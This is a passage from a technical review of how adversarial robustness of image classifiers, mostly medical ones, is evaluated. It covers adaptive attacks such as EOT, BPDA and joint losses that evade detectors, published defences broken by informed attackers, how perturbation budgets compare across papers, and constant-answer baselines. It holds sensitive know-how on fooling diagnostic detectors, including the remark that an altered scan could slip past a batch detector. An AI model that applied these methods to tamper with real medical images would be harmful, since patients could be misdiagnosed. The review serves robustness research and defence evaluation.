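A fixed attack suite searches for images that fool a particular model. If the defence adds a detector or filter that the attack's loss omits, the search doesn't look for images that evade it. The defence may then stop every image the suite produces while other images within the perturbation budget still get through. The AutoPGD test of SEViT had this gap because its loss omitted the five added classifiers.

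An adaptive attack includes the whole defence in its search. To beat a detector, for example, the attacker needs a single change within the budget that both causes a misclassification and gets past the detector.

Attacks designed against a specific defence have often succeeded. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 newer defences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

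### Three standard adaptations

**Attacking the classifier and detector together.** The attacker minimises

L(x′) + λ · D(x′),

where L is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer and D is the detector's suspicion score. If λ is too small, the detector flags the image. If it is too large, the image looks normal but the classifier still gets it right.

**Averaging over randomness.** When a defence adds random noise, the gradient from one run may point in a direction that is useless on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n random draws r₁, …, rₙ before each step:

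g = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(x, rᵢ), y).

PGD with this average is usually called PGD+EOT.

Suppose a defence compresses the image before classification, using a method such as JPEG that has no useful derivative. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced, runs the real compression to compute the prediction. To compute the gradient, it replaces the compression with a smooth approximation, often the identity function.

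The identity works well if h(x) is close to x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this holds for simple filters and JPEG but not for diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use an image generator to remove it. These purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so BPDA's gradient does not match what they do.

### The dispute over detecting medical adversarial examples

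Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that adversarial medical images are easy to detect. They attacked classifiers for retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma with FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They then trained four kinds of detector on the networks' internal features.

Two of the detectors had an AUC above 98% for every attack and dataset. One measures how densely the features of clean training images surround those of the new image (kernel density), and the other is a random forest trained on features from a late layer. The remaining two were less consistent, with AUCs of 64.8% and 86.5% on skin images attacked with FGSM.

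Detectors trained on FGSM images also recognised images from the other three attacks perfectly. However, Ma and colleagues made the training and test examples for this experiment from the same original images. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, so the result could not show whether an attacker who tries to avoid detection can succeed.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explained why ordinary attacks are so conspicuous. In a two-class network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to feature i in the last hidden layer is

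(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁),

where p₁ is the probability of the class the attacker wants and the w's are the final layer's weights. The first factor is always positive and the second never changes. Every step therefore pushes each feature in the same direction, and the image ends up where clean images are rare.

The attack adds a hierarchical feature constraint (HFC) to the loss. For each layer, it first models the features of clean target-class images as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. It then penalises the distance between the attacked image's features and the centre of the most likely cluster. The table shows detection AUC (%) for PGD with and without HFC, at a budget of 1/256.

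| Detector | Retina, PGD | Retina, PGD with HFC | Chest X-ray, PGD | Chest X-ray, PGD with HFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4 | 73.4 | 100 | 82.3 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6 | 73.2 | 100 | 49.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 | 23.1 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Neural network | 100 | 58.6 | 100 | 33.7 |

The attack still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of the retinal images and 90.9% of the X-rays. But the kernel density detector caught 50.5% of the adversarial X-rays at a threshold that rejects 10% of clean ones.

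An AUC of 0 means that the Mahalanobis detector scored every adversarial image as more normal than every clean image. Its rule had failed, but the two groups were still perfectly separable. A defender could catch these adversarial images by also rejecting images that are unusually close to the average. An attacker who knew of the new rule could then weaken the constraint.

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, states that the HFC attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. An attack aimed directly at the kernel density detector reduced its AUC on retinal images to 51.6%, compared with 74.2% for HFC. But an attack aimed at the local intrinsic dimensionality detector left its AUC at 93.4%, compared with 78.3% for HFC, because knowing the detector does not help if the attack's loss is hard to optimise.

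One row of that comparison is probably a copying error, because two different attacks, one on retinal images and the other on X-rays, have the same five AUCs.

Hiding an adversarial image from a detector can make it less likely to fool the classifier. When the attacker knew only that the classifier was a ResNet-50, adding HFC to the attack lowered its success rate on retinal images from 83.2% to 68.2%.

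### Medical Aegis

Yao, He and Zhou, three of the researchers behind HFC, then proposed a defence against it in *Medical Aegis* (2021). The defence combines JPEG compression with a detector called Shield, which reads features from several layers because their tests showed that attacks can change early layers less than late ones. They trained Shield on adversarial examples made to fool Shield itself.

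The Medical Aegis paper tested its defence against HFC and two other kinds of adaptive attack at a budget of 16/256. The strongest kind uses Shield's parameters and handles JPEG with BPDA. Against this attack, Shield alone had an AUC of 90% to 93%, and the complete defence had at least 98.7%. The paper therefore describes Medical Aegis as the first defence to deal successfully with strong adaptive attacks on medical images.

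The results also suggest that the search was not very strong. Yao and colleagues tried to strengthen their adaptive white-box attack by reducing the step size halfway through, but Shield's AUC was higher against this version in all four comparisons. An ordinary L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, with no knowledge of the detector, lowered the complete defence's AUC to 92.3% on retinal images. If the Carlini-Wagner attack's limit of 8/256 is a plain Euclidean length, the adaptive attack could have made all the same changes, yet it lowered the AUC less.

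The description of the white-box attack is also confusing. Shield gives clean images a high score, so an attacker should raise the adversarial image's score, but the paper describes reducing it. The code probably did raise the score, since Shield did worse against this attack than against HFC. An independent attack on the released defence would be better evidence than any of these tests.

### Five medical defences against an informed attacker

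Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, did this kind of outside test on five published defences. They adapted the attack to each one:

- MGM, a detector, fits a Gaussian distribution to the last hidden layer's features. Its likelihood formula made the search unstable, so the attack used the plain distance from the centre instead.
- GMM combines adversarial training with a detector that has a separate Gaussian for each class. The attack first lowered the classifier's confidence in the true class, then raised both the classifier's and the detector's confidence in the nearest wrong class.
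- The ensemble averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. The attack computed an FGSM step for each network and averaged the steps.
- The denoiser is a network built into the classifier. The attack used substitute models with the same defence and transferred the results.
- The RBF defence adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from learned centres. The attack used many small steps and kept the best result from several algorithms.

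The table gives accuracy (%) for classification and Dice (%) for segmentation. The original attack is the one from the defence's own paper.

| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
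| RBF | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Retinal scan (OCT) | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF, segmentation | Brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, segmentation | Skin | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 50 percentage points in the six classification tests. Levy and colleagues kept the L∞ limit from each original paper, so larger changes to the images do not explain the drop.

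The five attacks required very different amounts of knowledge. The MGM attack used the detector's statistics. The denoiser attack did not access the target model, so it was a fair test of a defence whose designers had claimed robustness only against attackers with limited knowledge. The RBF attack was mainly a more thorough version of an ordinary attack, so part of that defence's original score came from a weak search. On skin images, Dice was even higher under the original attack than on clean images.

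AutoPGD, a good fixed attack, had probably already exposed the weakness of the RBF design. It broke a digit classifier from a 2019 paper by Taghanaki and colleagues, and the RBF design seems to come from the same paper.

Levy and colleagues had to rebuild two of the five defences. The published ensemble performed poorly on the available scans even without an attack, and so did the RBF network, whose original code they could not obtain. They used ResNet-20 and ResNet-34 instead. The ensemble row and the three RBF rows in the table are therefore evidence against the defences' designs, but the original models might have scored somewhat differently.

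Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals secure their imaging networks and use digital signatures to check that nobody has altered a scan. They also advise researchers to attack their own defences before publishing them.

### A detector said to rule out adaptive attacks

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) presents a detector for radiology that adds random Gaussian noise to an image and flags the image if the prediction changes by more than a threshold. On chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, it caught an average of 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

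They cite the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as one of the method's strengths in their conclusion, but they did not try one. They argue that an attack that resists noise is hard to create because noise destroys the adversarial change while barely affecting the image.

The linear model used earlier to explain FGSM shows a problem with this argument. Changing each of n pixel values by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by εmn. Random noise of size σ shifts it by only about σm√n, because most of the effects cancel. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.03 and a 224 by 224 colour image, the adversarial shift is about 130 times the shift from noise, even though the noise is three times as large at each pixel. Deep networks are not linear, but noise that looks much stronger than a perturbation may not cancel it.

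The detector probably worked because the researchers' attacks (FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method, PGD and DeepFool) all stopped as soon as the label changed. This left each image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An adaptive attacker would use EOT to average over noisy copies and continue until noise no longer changed the wrong label. The prediction would then change little when the detector added noise, much as it does for a clean image.

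To support the claim, the researchers would need to run that attack and count it as successful only when the classifier is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. They would also need to show that the attack works when given more steps and a very large perturbation budget, because failure at a budget large enough to erase the image would mean the search is broken.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, reports such checks. Its adaptive attack differentiates through almost the entire defence and averages over the noise. Running the attack for longer, with an extra AutoPGD restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the shorter attack had overestimated the second purifier's robustness. At a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any image almost uniformly grey, the purifiers still had 30%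 and 35% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may be lucky guessing, but it could also mean the attack was still too weak.

Even if a well-run adaptive attack failed, showing "inability" would still require a proof. Randomized smoothing can provide one for a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, but the proof covers only small changes when the noise is small. With σ = 0.03 and 99.9% of the votes for one class, it covers L2 changes of up to about 0.09, whereas changing every value in the image by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 3.9.

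### Why purification and adversarial training get different attacks

Diffusion purifiers are difficult to attack because each prediction runs a large network many times, and storing everything needed for the exact gradient can take too much memory. Researchers therefore used BPDA or the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that both shortcuts make the defences look more robust than they are. When they could not differentiate through the full process, they attacked a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

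| Purifier | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | Not given | 24.1% |

DiffPure's accuracy under PGD+EOT was 74.4% when the gradient was computed with the adjoint method, so the choice of gradient method accounts for a difference of nearly 28 points. AutoAttack was 17 points weaker than PGD+EOT on DiffPure and 26 points weaker on ADP. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD+EOT for diffusion purifiers, with gradients taken directly through the defence where possible.

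Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, follow this advice in a study of natural images, scoring purifiers with PGD+EOT and adversarially trained models with AutoAttack. Like Lee and Kim, they explain that PGD tends to overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained models because those models were trained on PGD examples. Adding EOT would not help, because it would only average identical gradients from a model without randomness.

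Using different attacks is reasonable if each kind of defence faces the attack that is stronger against it. Running both attacks on every model and keeping the lower score is safest, and Zhang and colleagues did this for their own defence. Their defence scored 67.5% under PGD+EOT at 8/255, compared with 63.4% under AutoAttack for the best adversarially trained model of the same size.

The 67.5% in that comparison also assumes that every image in a batch is adversarial. DDAD examines images in batches of 100. If a batch looks clean as a whole, its images go straight to an ordinary classifier. Otherwise, a denoiser cleans them all first. Zhang and colleagues found that a batch with few adversarial images often passes as clean. In a hospital, someone who altered one scan in a batch of 100 could probably avoid the denoiser without changing the attack.

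### Can adaptive attacks be standardised?

An adaptive attack has to be designed for each defence, so it is harder to standardise than a fixed suite, which gives every defence the same test. A low score may reflect a weak defence or an especially skilful attacker, and a high score may reflect a lack of effort by the attacker. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell under successive attacks, from 71.29% in its original evaluation to 51.13% with Lee and Kim's method on the same architecture, and then to 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024).

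The computation required is another obstacle. Lee and Kim use 200 steps with 20 random draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for the PGD test in Dong and colleagues' medical benchmark. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier processed 16 images a day on one Nvidia A100. At that speed, Lee and Kim's sample of 512 images would take 32 days. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one competing defence out of its adaptive test because testing it needed too much computation, and assumed that this defence would behave like a similar one.

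Evaluators must also choose how to score a randomised defence. If it classifies an attacked image correctly in nine runs out of ten, they can score it on that image as 90% correct or as broken. Scoring it as broken suits an attacker who can submit the same scan repeatedly, but also penalises the defence for random errors unrelated to the attack.

Even a published protocol can change when others use it. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses Lee and Kim's PGD+EOT attack as its hard test, but with five random draws instead of 20, which gives a noisier gradient. Researchers can still standardise what they report, including the number of draws, how they computed the gradient, and which parts of the defence the attack's loss covers. They can also run AutoAttack as a common minimum and add an adaptive attack. For a medical defence that relies on detection or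 filtering, the adaptive attack is more important.

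## Does the same perturbation budget mean the same thing in two papers?

Two papers can both report accuracy at ε = 8/255 yet allow the attacker very different changes. To know what the budget permits, the reader also needs the norm, the image size, the pixel scale and, for scans, the intensity range the scale covers.

### Norm and image size

An L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the total change it permits grows with the number of values. If all n values change by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. The table applies this to a budget of 8/255.

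| Image | Values | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96, grey | 9,216 | 3.0 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 512 × 512, grey | 262,144 | 16.1 |
| 96 × 96 × 96 volume | 884,736 | 29.5 |

By contrast, the same L2 budget allows a smaller average change per value in a larger image. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 3.0 alters every value of the small grey image by 8/255, but every value of the colour image by only 2/255.

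An L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Suppose a calcification on a mammogram covers ten pixels and is 100 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing it takes an L2 change of about 1.2, well within a limit of 3.0. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would leave most of the calcification's contrast in place.

Scores in one norm therefore cannot be converted into the other. An evaluator can conclude only that robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least as high as at the L2 limit in the table, because the L2 limit permits all the same changes and many more.

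Some papers average the perturbation over all the values in the image. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a study of pathology images, expresses its L2 limit as a root mean squared difference and its L1 limit as a mean absolute difference. The same limit then allows the same typical change per pixel at any resolution, although a larger image still gives the attacker more values to alter. A reader who mistook the root mean squared limit for an ordinary L2 norm would be wrong by a factor of 388 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

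### Pixel scale and bit depth

Most networks take a rescaled image u = (x − μ)/σ as input, where x runs from 0 to 1. A limit of ε on changes to u allows x to change by up to σε. If μ and σ are both 0.5, u runs from −1 to 1, and 8/255 on that scale equals 4/255 on the original one. ImageNet models commonly use standard deviations (σ) of about 0.225, for which 8/255 equals 1.8/255 on the original scale.

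Curl and colleagues rescaled their images to between −1 and 1 and list budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, but do not state which scale the budgets refer to. If they applied the budgets after rescaling, these are equivalent to 1/255 to 16/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a paper on financial charts, avoids this ambiguity by defining its budgets on raw pixels from 0 to 1 and converting them for models that take standardised inputs.

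The number of brightness levels matters too. A budget of 8/255 is eight levels on an 8-bit image, but about 128 levels on the 12-bit images many scanners store, which have 4,096 levels. Very small changes can disappear when an attacked image is saved in 8-bit format, because rounding removes any change of less than half a level.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) ran most of the attacks in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* at budgets between 0.00025 and 0.0015. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these budgets are 0.06 to 0.38 of one 8-bit level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase the whole perturbation, as it would at SMA's retinal budget. The attacks still measure how sensitive the networks are, but they assume an attacker who can alter pixel values after the software has loaded the image.

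### Hounsfield units

CT scanners measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU), where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Researchers usually keep only a window of these values and rescale it to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of 12.5 HU under a 400-unit window, but about 128 HU over a 4,096-unit range.

*Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) gives enough information to convert its perturbation budget to Hounsfield units (HU). The budget is 0.03 times the intensity range, which runs from −100 to 240 HU, so each voxel can change by up to about 10 HU.

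The conversion is harder for *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, which gives ε on "normalized" images without stating the range in HU. The network detects small inserts in a plastic test object, some of which differ from the background by only 45 HU. An attacker can darken the insert and brighten the background, so a limit of 22.5 HU is enough to erase that difference. At ε = 8/255, a 400 HU range would leave 20 of the 45 HU, but any range wider than about 720 HU would let the attacker remove the insert completely. The correct output would then be that no insert is present, and counting it as an error would underestimate the network's robustness.

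The study's one-step attack succeeded on up to 75% of images at budgets between about 0.002 and 0.05. A budget of 0.05 allows changes of up to 20 HU under a 400 HU window and 205 HU over the full range. The attack is not designed to erase the insert, but doing so would be impossible only under the 20 HU limit.

A budget may limit changes to the scanner's measurements instead of the image. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) uses L∞ limits of 0.01 and 0.025 on the measurements, before software reconstructs the image from them. Every pixel depends on many measurements, so the resulting change in Hounsfield units (HU) depends on the reconstruction method.

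### Budgets in medical papers

Many papers take 8/255 from work on CIFAR-10, but others choose a smaller limit. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its datasets and 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to keep the changes hard to see and avoid altering the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255 and repeats part of its work at 8/255. *Evaluating Retinal Disease Diagnosis with an Interpretable Lightweight CNN Model* goes much higher and describes a network as resilient up to an ε of 0.1.

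*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) gives no unit for its perturbation budget, ε. It reports the accuracy of adversarially trained networks at an ε of 10 for chest X-rays, 1 for skin images and 4 for cross-sectional retinal scans (OCT). It also states that pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ε of 1 or more would let the attacker replace any image with any other, yet one network kept 82.1% accuracy on X-rays at an ε of 10.

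The unit is probably 1/255, because the training budgets are 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255. If so, the attacks on the X-ray networks were more than three times as large as those used in training, while the attacks on the OCT networks were less than half as large. Accuracies on the three kinds of image are therefore not comparable.

The table converts these budgets to steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

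| Study | Budget as stated | Steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, main tests | 0.00025 to 0.0015 | 0.06 to 0.38, if pixels run from 0 to 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | 1/255 to 8/255 | 1 to 8 |
| *SORA*, tissue images | 3/255 | 3 |
| *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* | 4/255 | 4 |
| *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* | 0.03 of the range | 7.7 |
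| Rodriguez and colleagues, X-ray, skin, OCT | 10, 1, 4 | 10, 1, 4, if the unit is 1/255 |
| *Evaluating Retinal Disease Diagnosis with an Interpretable Lightweight CNN Model* | 0.1 | 25.5, if pixels run from 0 to 1 |
| Curl and colleagues | 2/255 to 32/255 | 2 to 32, or 1 to 16 |

The largest budget is about 500 times the smallest. The retinal network appears resilient at 0.1 because FGSM takes a single step, which is unreliable over such a long distance.

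Some attacks, such as DAG, which limits only the size of each step, have no pixel budget to convert. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) compared pixel attacks at 8/255 with a frequency attack that has its own limit, q_max, set to 30. On one set of abdominal CT scans, the frequency attack lowered Dice by 56 points on average, compared with 41 for PGD. On heart MRI, PGD lowered it by 62 points and the frequency attack by 33. Neither comparison shows which attack searches better, because there is no way to convert between a pixel limit of 8/255 and a q_max of 30.

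### Rankings that depend on the budget

Even when two papers define ε the same way, the value they choose can change which defence is most accurate. The table gives accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for the five adversarially trained networks in the two-class skin test by Dong and colleagues.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 61.2 | 57.9 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
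| TRADES | 62.3 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 41.5 | 18.9 |
| MART | 61.1 | 58.9 | 56.4 | 49.7 | 32.3 |
| Multi-Perturbations | 61.2 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 35.7 |
| HAT | 68.6 | 63.2 | 57.6 | 44.1 | 22.3 |

HAT ranks first at 1/255 and 2/255 but fourth at 4/255 and 8/255. MART leads at 4/255 and Multi-Perturbations training at 8/255, though each by less than one point. On the three-class version of the task, HAT falls from first at 1/255 to last at 8/255.

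HAT has the highest clean accuracy but loses accuracy fastest as the perturbation budget grows. At a very small budget, robust accuracy is close to clean accuracy, so the ranking mostly reflects how well the networks classify unaltered images. Dong and colleagues conclude that PGD training and MART give better robustness than TRADES and HAT. On this task, that holds at 4/255 and 8/255 but not at 1/255, where HAT leads PGD training and MART by more than four points.

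The training budget has a similar effect. On chest X-rays, the survey's PGD-trained network had an AUC of 73.6% on clean images when trained at 4/255 and 71.4% when trained at 8/255. Under attack, the network trained at 8/255 had the higher AUC at every budget, even at 1/255, where it scored 67.1% compared with 65.9% for the one trained at 4/255.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found the same problem on CIFAR-10. Of four defended networks, the one with standard adversarial training had the lowest error at a budget of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also proved that, for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

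Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, a network trained against L2 attacks was more robust than one trained to resist both L∞ and L1 changes, but at an L2 budget of 0.1 it was less robust. Both budgets are common in the literature, but they also differ in size, because an L∞ budget of 2/255 allows an L2 change of up to 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image.

A large budget can hide differences between models. In the pathology study, AutoAttack at 0.0015 changed the prediction on 48.7% of images for an undefended ResNet and 13.3% for an undefended vision transformer. At 0.1, the rates were 54.9% and 55.8%. AutoAttack and Square Attack had exactly the same success rate on each network at 0.1, which suggests that both made the network misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly. The transformer was more robust at tiny budgets but not at 0.1, and the study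 tested no budgets in between.

### What a clinician notices

The usual reason for a small budget is that a person should not notice the change, but a norm is a poor guide to what people notice. Adding 8/255 to every pixel makes an image slightly brighter, while adding it to some pixels and subtracting it from their neighbours produces grain. Both changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

The attack algorithm also affects how visible the change is. Malik and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD at the same limit of 8/255, and FGSM reduced a perceptual similarity score more. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full limit, whereas PGD can change many pixels by less.

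One rule of thumb for whether a change is visible uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −20 times the base-10 logarithm of the root mean squared change. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, a study of non-medical images, cites earlier work in which people could not see changes with a PSNR above 40 decibels and a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.985. If every pixel changes by the full budget, PSNR is 42 decibels at 2/255, 36 at 4/255 and 30 at 8/255. By this rule, the common budget of 8/255 can produce visible noise.

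To test visibility directly, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues altered three pathology images with PGD at 50 strengths and asked a doctor, who did not know the strengths, whether noise was detectable. The estimated detection threshold was 0.19 for noise computed on a ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on a vision transformer, so visibility differed between two kinds of noise with the same L∞ limit.

Three images and one observer are too few to set a standard, and the thresholds look high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the thresholds correspond to changes of 48 and 33 brightness levels, which should be easy to see. If the budgets applied to inputs standardised the way ImageNet images usually are, the changes would be about 11 and 7 levels, which is more believable.

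A perturbation can also be visible without changing the diagnosis, since a radiologist may notice grain on an X-ray and still read it correctly. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports that a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images in the single-disease task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task.

These percentages describe the paper's diffusion attack, which has no limit on pixel changes. The paper reports no clinician readings for its FGSM or PGD images, so the percentages cannot be used to justify any particular ε. It also calls for a larger test with several radiologists. The attack may have changed the visible signs of disease in the 26.2% of multi-disease images that the clinician read differently, so the classifier's new answer for those images was not necessarily wrong.

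The same study describes the noise from both attacks as visible, with an average SSIM of 0.52 for FGSM and 0.81 for PGD. A budget that allows visible noise should be large enough to fool an undefended network, so PGD's weak results in this study probably come from a poor search rather than a small budget.

Curl and colleagues argue that attack success is almost unrelated to the size or visibility of the perturbation. Their white-box success rate on convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the budget grew 16-fold. But a rate that starts at 93% has little room to rise, especially on networks that were not trained for the diagnoses. Their smallest budget was therefore already too large to test whether success depends on perturbation size.

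### Accuracy curves

Plotting accuracy against ε avoids having to choose one budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this using error, which is one minus accuracy. The practice was still uncommon in the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues examined from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and only five covered a wide range.

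Readers can also use a curve to see when authors have picked a favourable budget. Rodriguez and colleagues compared undefended networks in a table at the budgets that gave the largest gap between the most and least robust. On X-rays, at an ε of 1, a five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-50 kept 0.8%. The table alone would exaggerate the usual advantage of small networks, but the paper also plots accuracy for ε from 0.01 to 10, so readers can check how the gap changes.

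Plots of accuracy against perturbation budget for medical networks need several points below 8/255. Ma and colleagues found that medical networks can be more vulnerable than networks for natural images, and in the survey, AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to between 7% and 37%. Larger budgets are still needed to compare defended networks and to check that accuracy eventually falls to near zero.

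Testing several budgets need not multiply the computing time. A perturbation that fools the model at 1/255 is also allowed at every larger budget in the same norm, so at each larger budget the evaluator can attack only the images the model still classifies correctly. This also prevents the measured accuracy from rising with ε, as it did under FGSM in the survey's four-grade retinal test.

Unlike a classifier, a detector may perform better as the perturbation budget grows. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that larger perturbations do more damage to cancer-imaging classifiers but are also easier to detect. Results can therefore overstate a detector's performance if it is tested only at a large budget, or a classifier's robustness if it is tested only at a small one.

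Reducing a curve to a single number brings back the original problem, because the ranking can depend on the range of budgets averaged. With linear interpolation between the points in the skin table, mean accuracy from 0 to 4/255 is 57.0% for HAT and 55.3% for Multi-Perturbations training. From 0 to 8/255, Multi-Perturbations training is ahead, at 48.8% to HAT's 45.1%.

When two curves cross, someone still has to decide which budgets matter. Risse and colleagues argue that this depends on the data, and that the customary values come without stated reasons. For CT, the contrast of the finding provides a reason for choosing a budget. For the test object with 45-unit inserts, a curve in Hounsfield units could have a mark at 22.5, beyond which the attacker can remove the inserts that the network is supposed to find.

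## What should a robustness score be compared with?

No attack can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same diagnosis. If it always gives the most common diagnosis, its robust accuracy equals that diagnosis's share of the test set, for every norm and attack budget. Such a classifier is useless to a doctor, so a defended network's robust accuracy is evidence of robust diagnosis only if it exceeds that share.

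Adversarial training can push a network towards giving the same diagnosis for every image. If the attack can hide the signs of disease in the training images, the network may reduce its loss by ignoring those signs and relying on how common each diagnosis is. The risk is probably greatest with large attack budgets and small, unbalanced datasets.

### The constant answer in the survey's benchmark

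*2D alpha-shapes to quantify retinal microvasculature morphology* reports that, after corrections, Messidor has 547 images without retinopathy (grade 0) and 149, 239 and 252 in grades 1 to 3. A classifier that always answered "grade 0" would be right on 46.1% of these images.

For the two-class version, the baseline depends on how researchers group the grades. *Learned Pre-Processing for Automatic Diabetic Retinopathy Detection on Eye Fundus Images* (2020) separates grade 0 from the rest, so always answering "unhealthy" would score 53.9% on the full dataset. *CANet* (2019) separates grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 and 3, which raises the baseline to 58.6%. Dong and colleagues do not specify a grouping in their description of the datasets.

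*Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman and colleagues, 2017) lists 393 benign moles among the 600 test images in ISIC 2017 and 78 among the 150 validation images. The survey's networks were probably tested on all 750, because three of the six clean scores on the three-class task are impossible with 600 images. If so, always answering "benign mole" would score 62.8%. In the two-class version, always choosing the more common class would score at least that much, whichever two of the original classes are combined.

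The table compares these baselines with the best of the five defended ResNet-18 networks in each column. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Task | Constant answer | Best clean | Best at 2/255 | Best at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor, four grades | About 46% | 47.3% | 43.0% | 36.7% |
| Messidor, two classes | About 54% or 59% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 49.2% |
| ISIC, three classes | 62.8% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 22.5% |
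| ISIC, two classes | At least 62.8% | 68.6% | 57.6% | 35.7% |

At 8/255, always predicting the most common class almost certainly beats all 20 defended networks. On two-class Messidor, this holds for any split or grouping, because the larger class contains at least half of the images. On the three-class skin task, it even beats the undefended ResNet-18, which scores 60.0% on clean images.

The larger Wide-ResNet networks do not solve the problem. At 8/255, their defended versions score 40.3% to 43.9% on four-grade Messidor and 31.8% to 34.7% on the three-class skin task.

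These networks may still have learned something useful. A network that predicts rare diagnoses can find more disease than a constant classifier while making more errors overall, so a reader cannot tell it from a bad network by accuracy alone.

### Is the MART network nearly constant?

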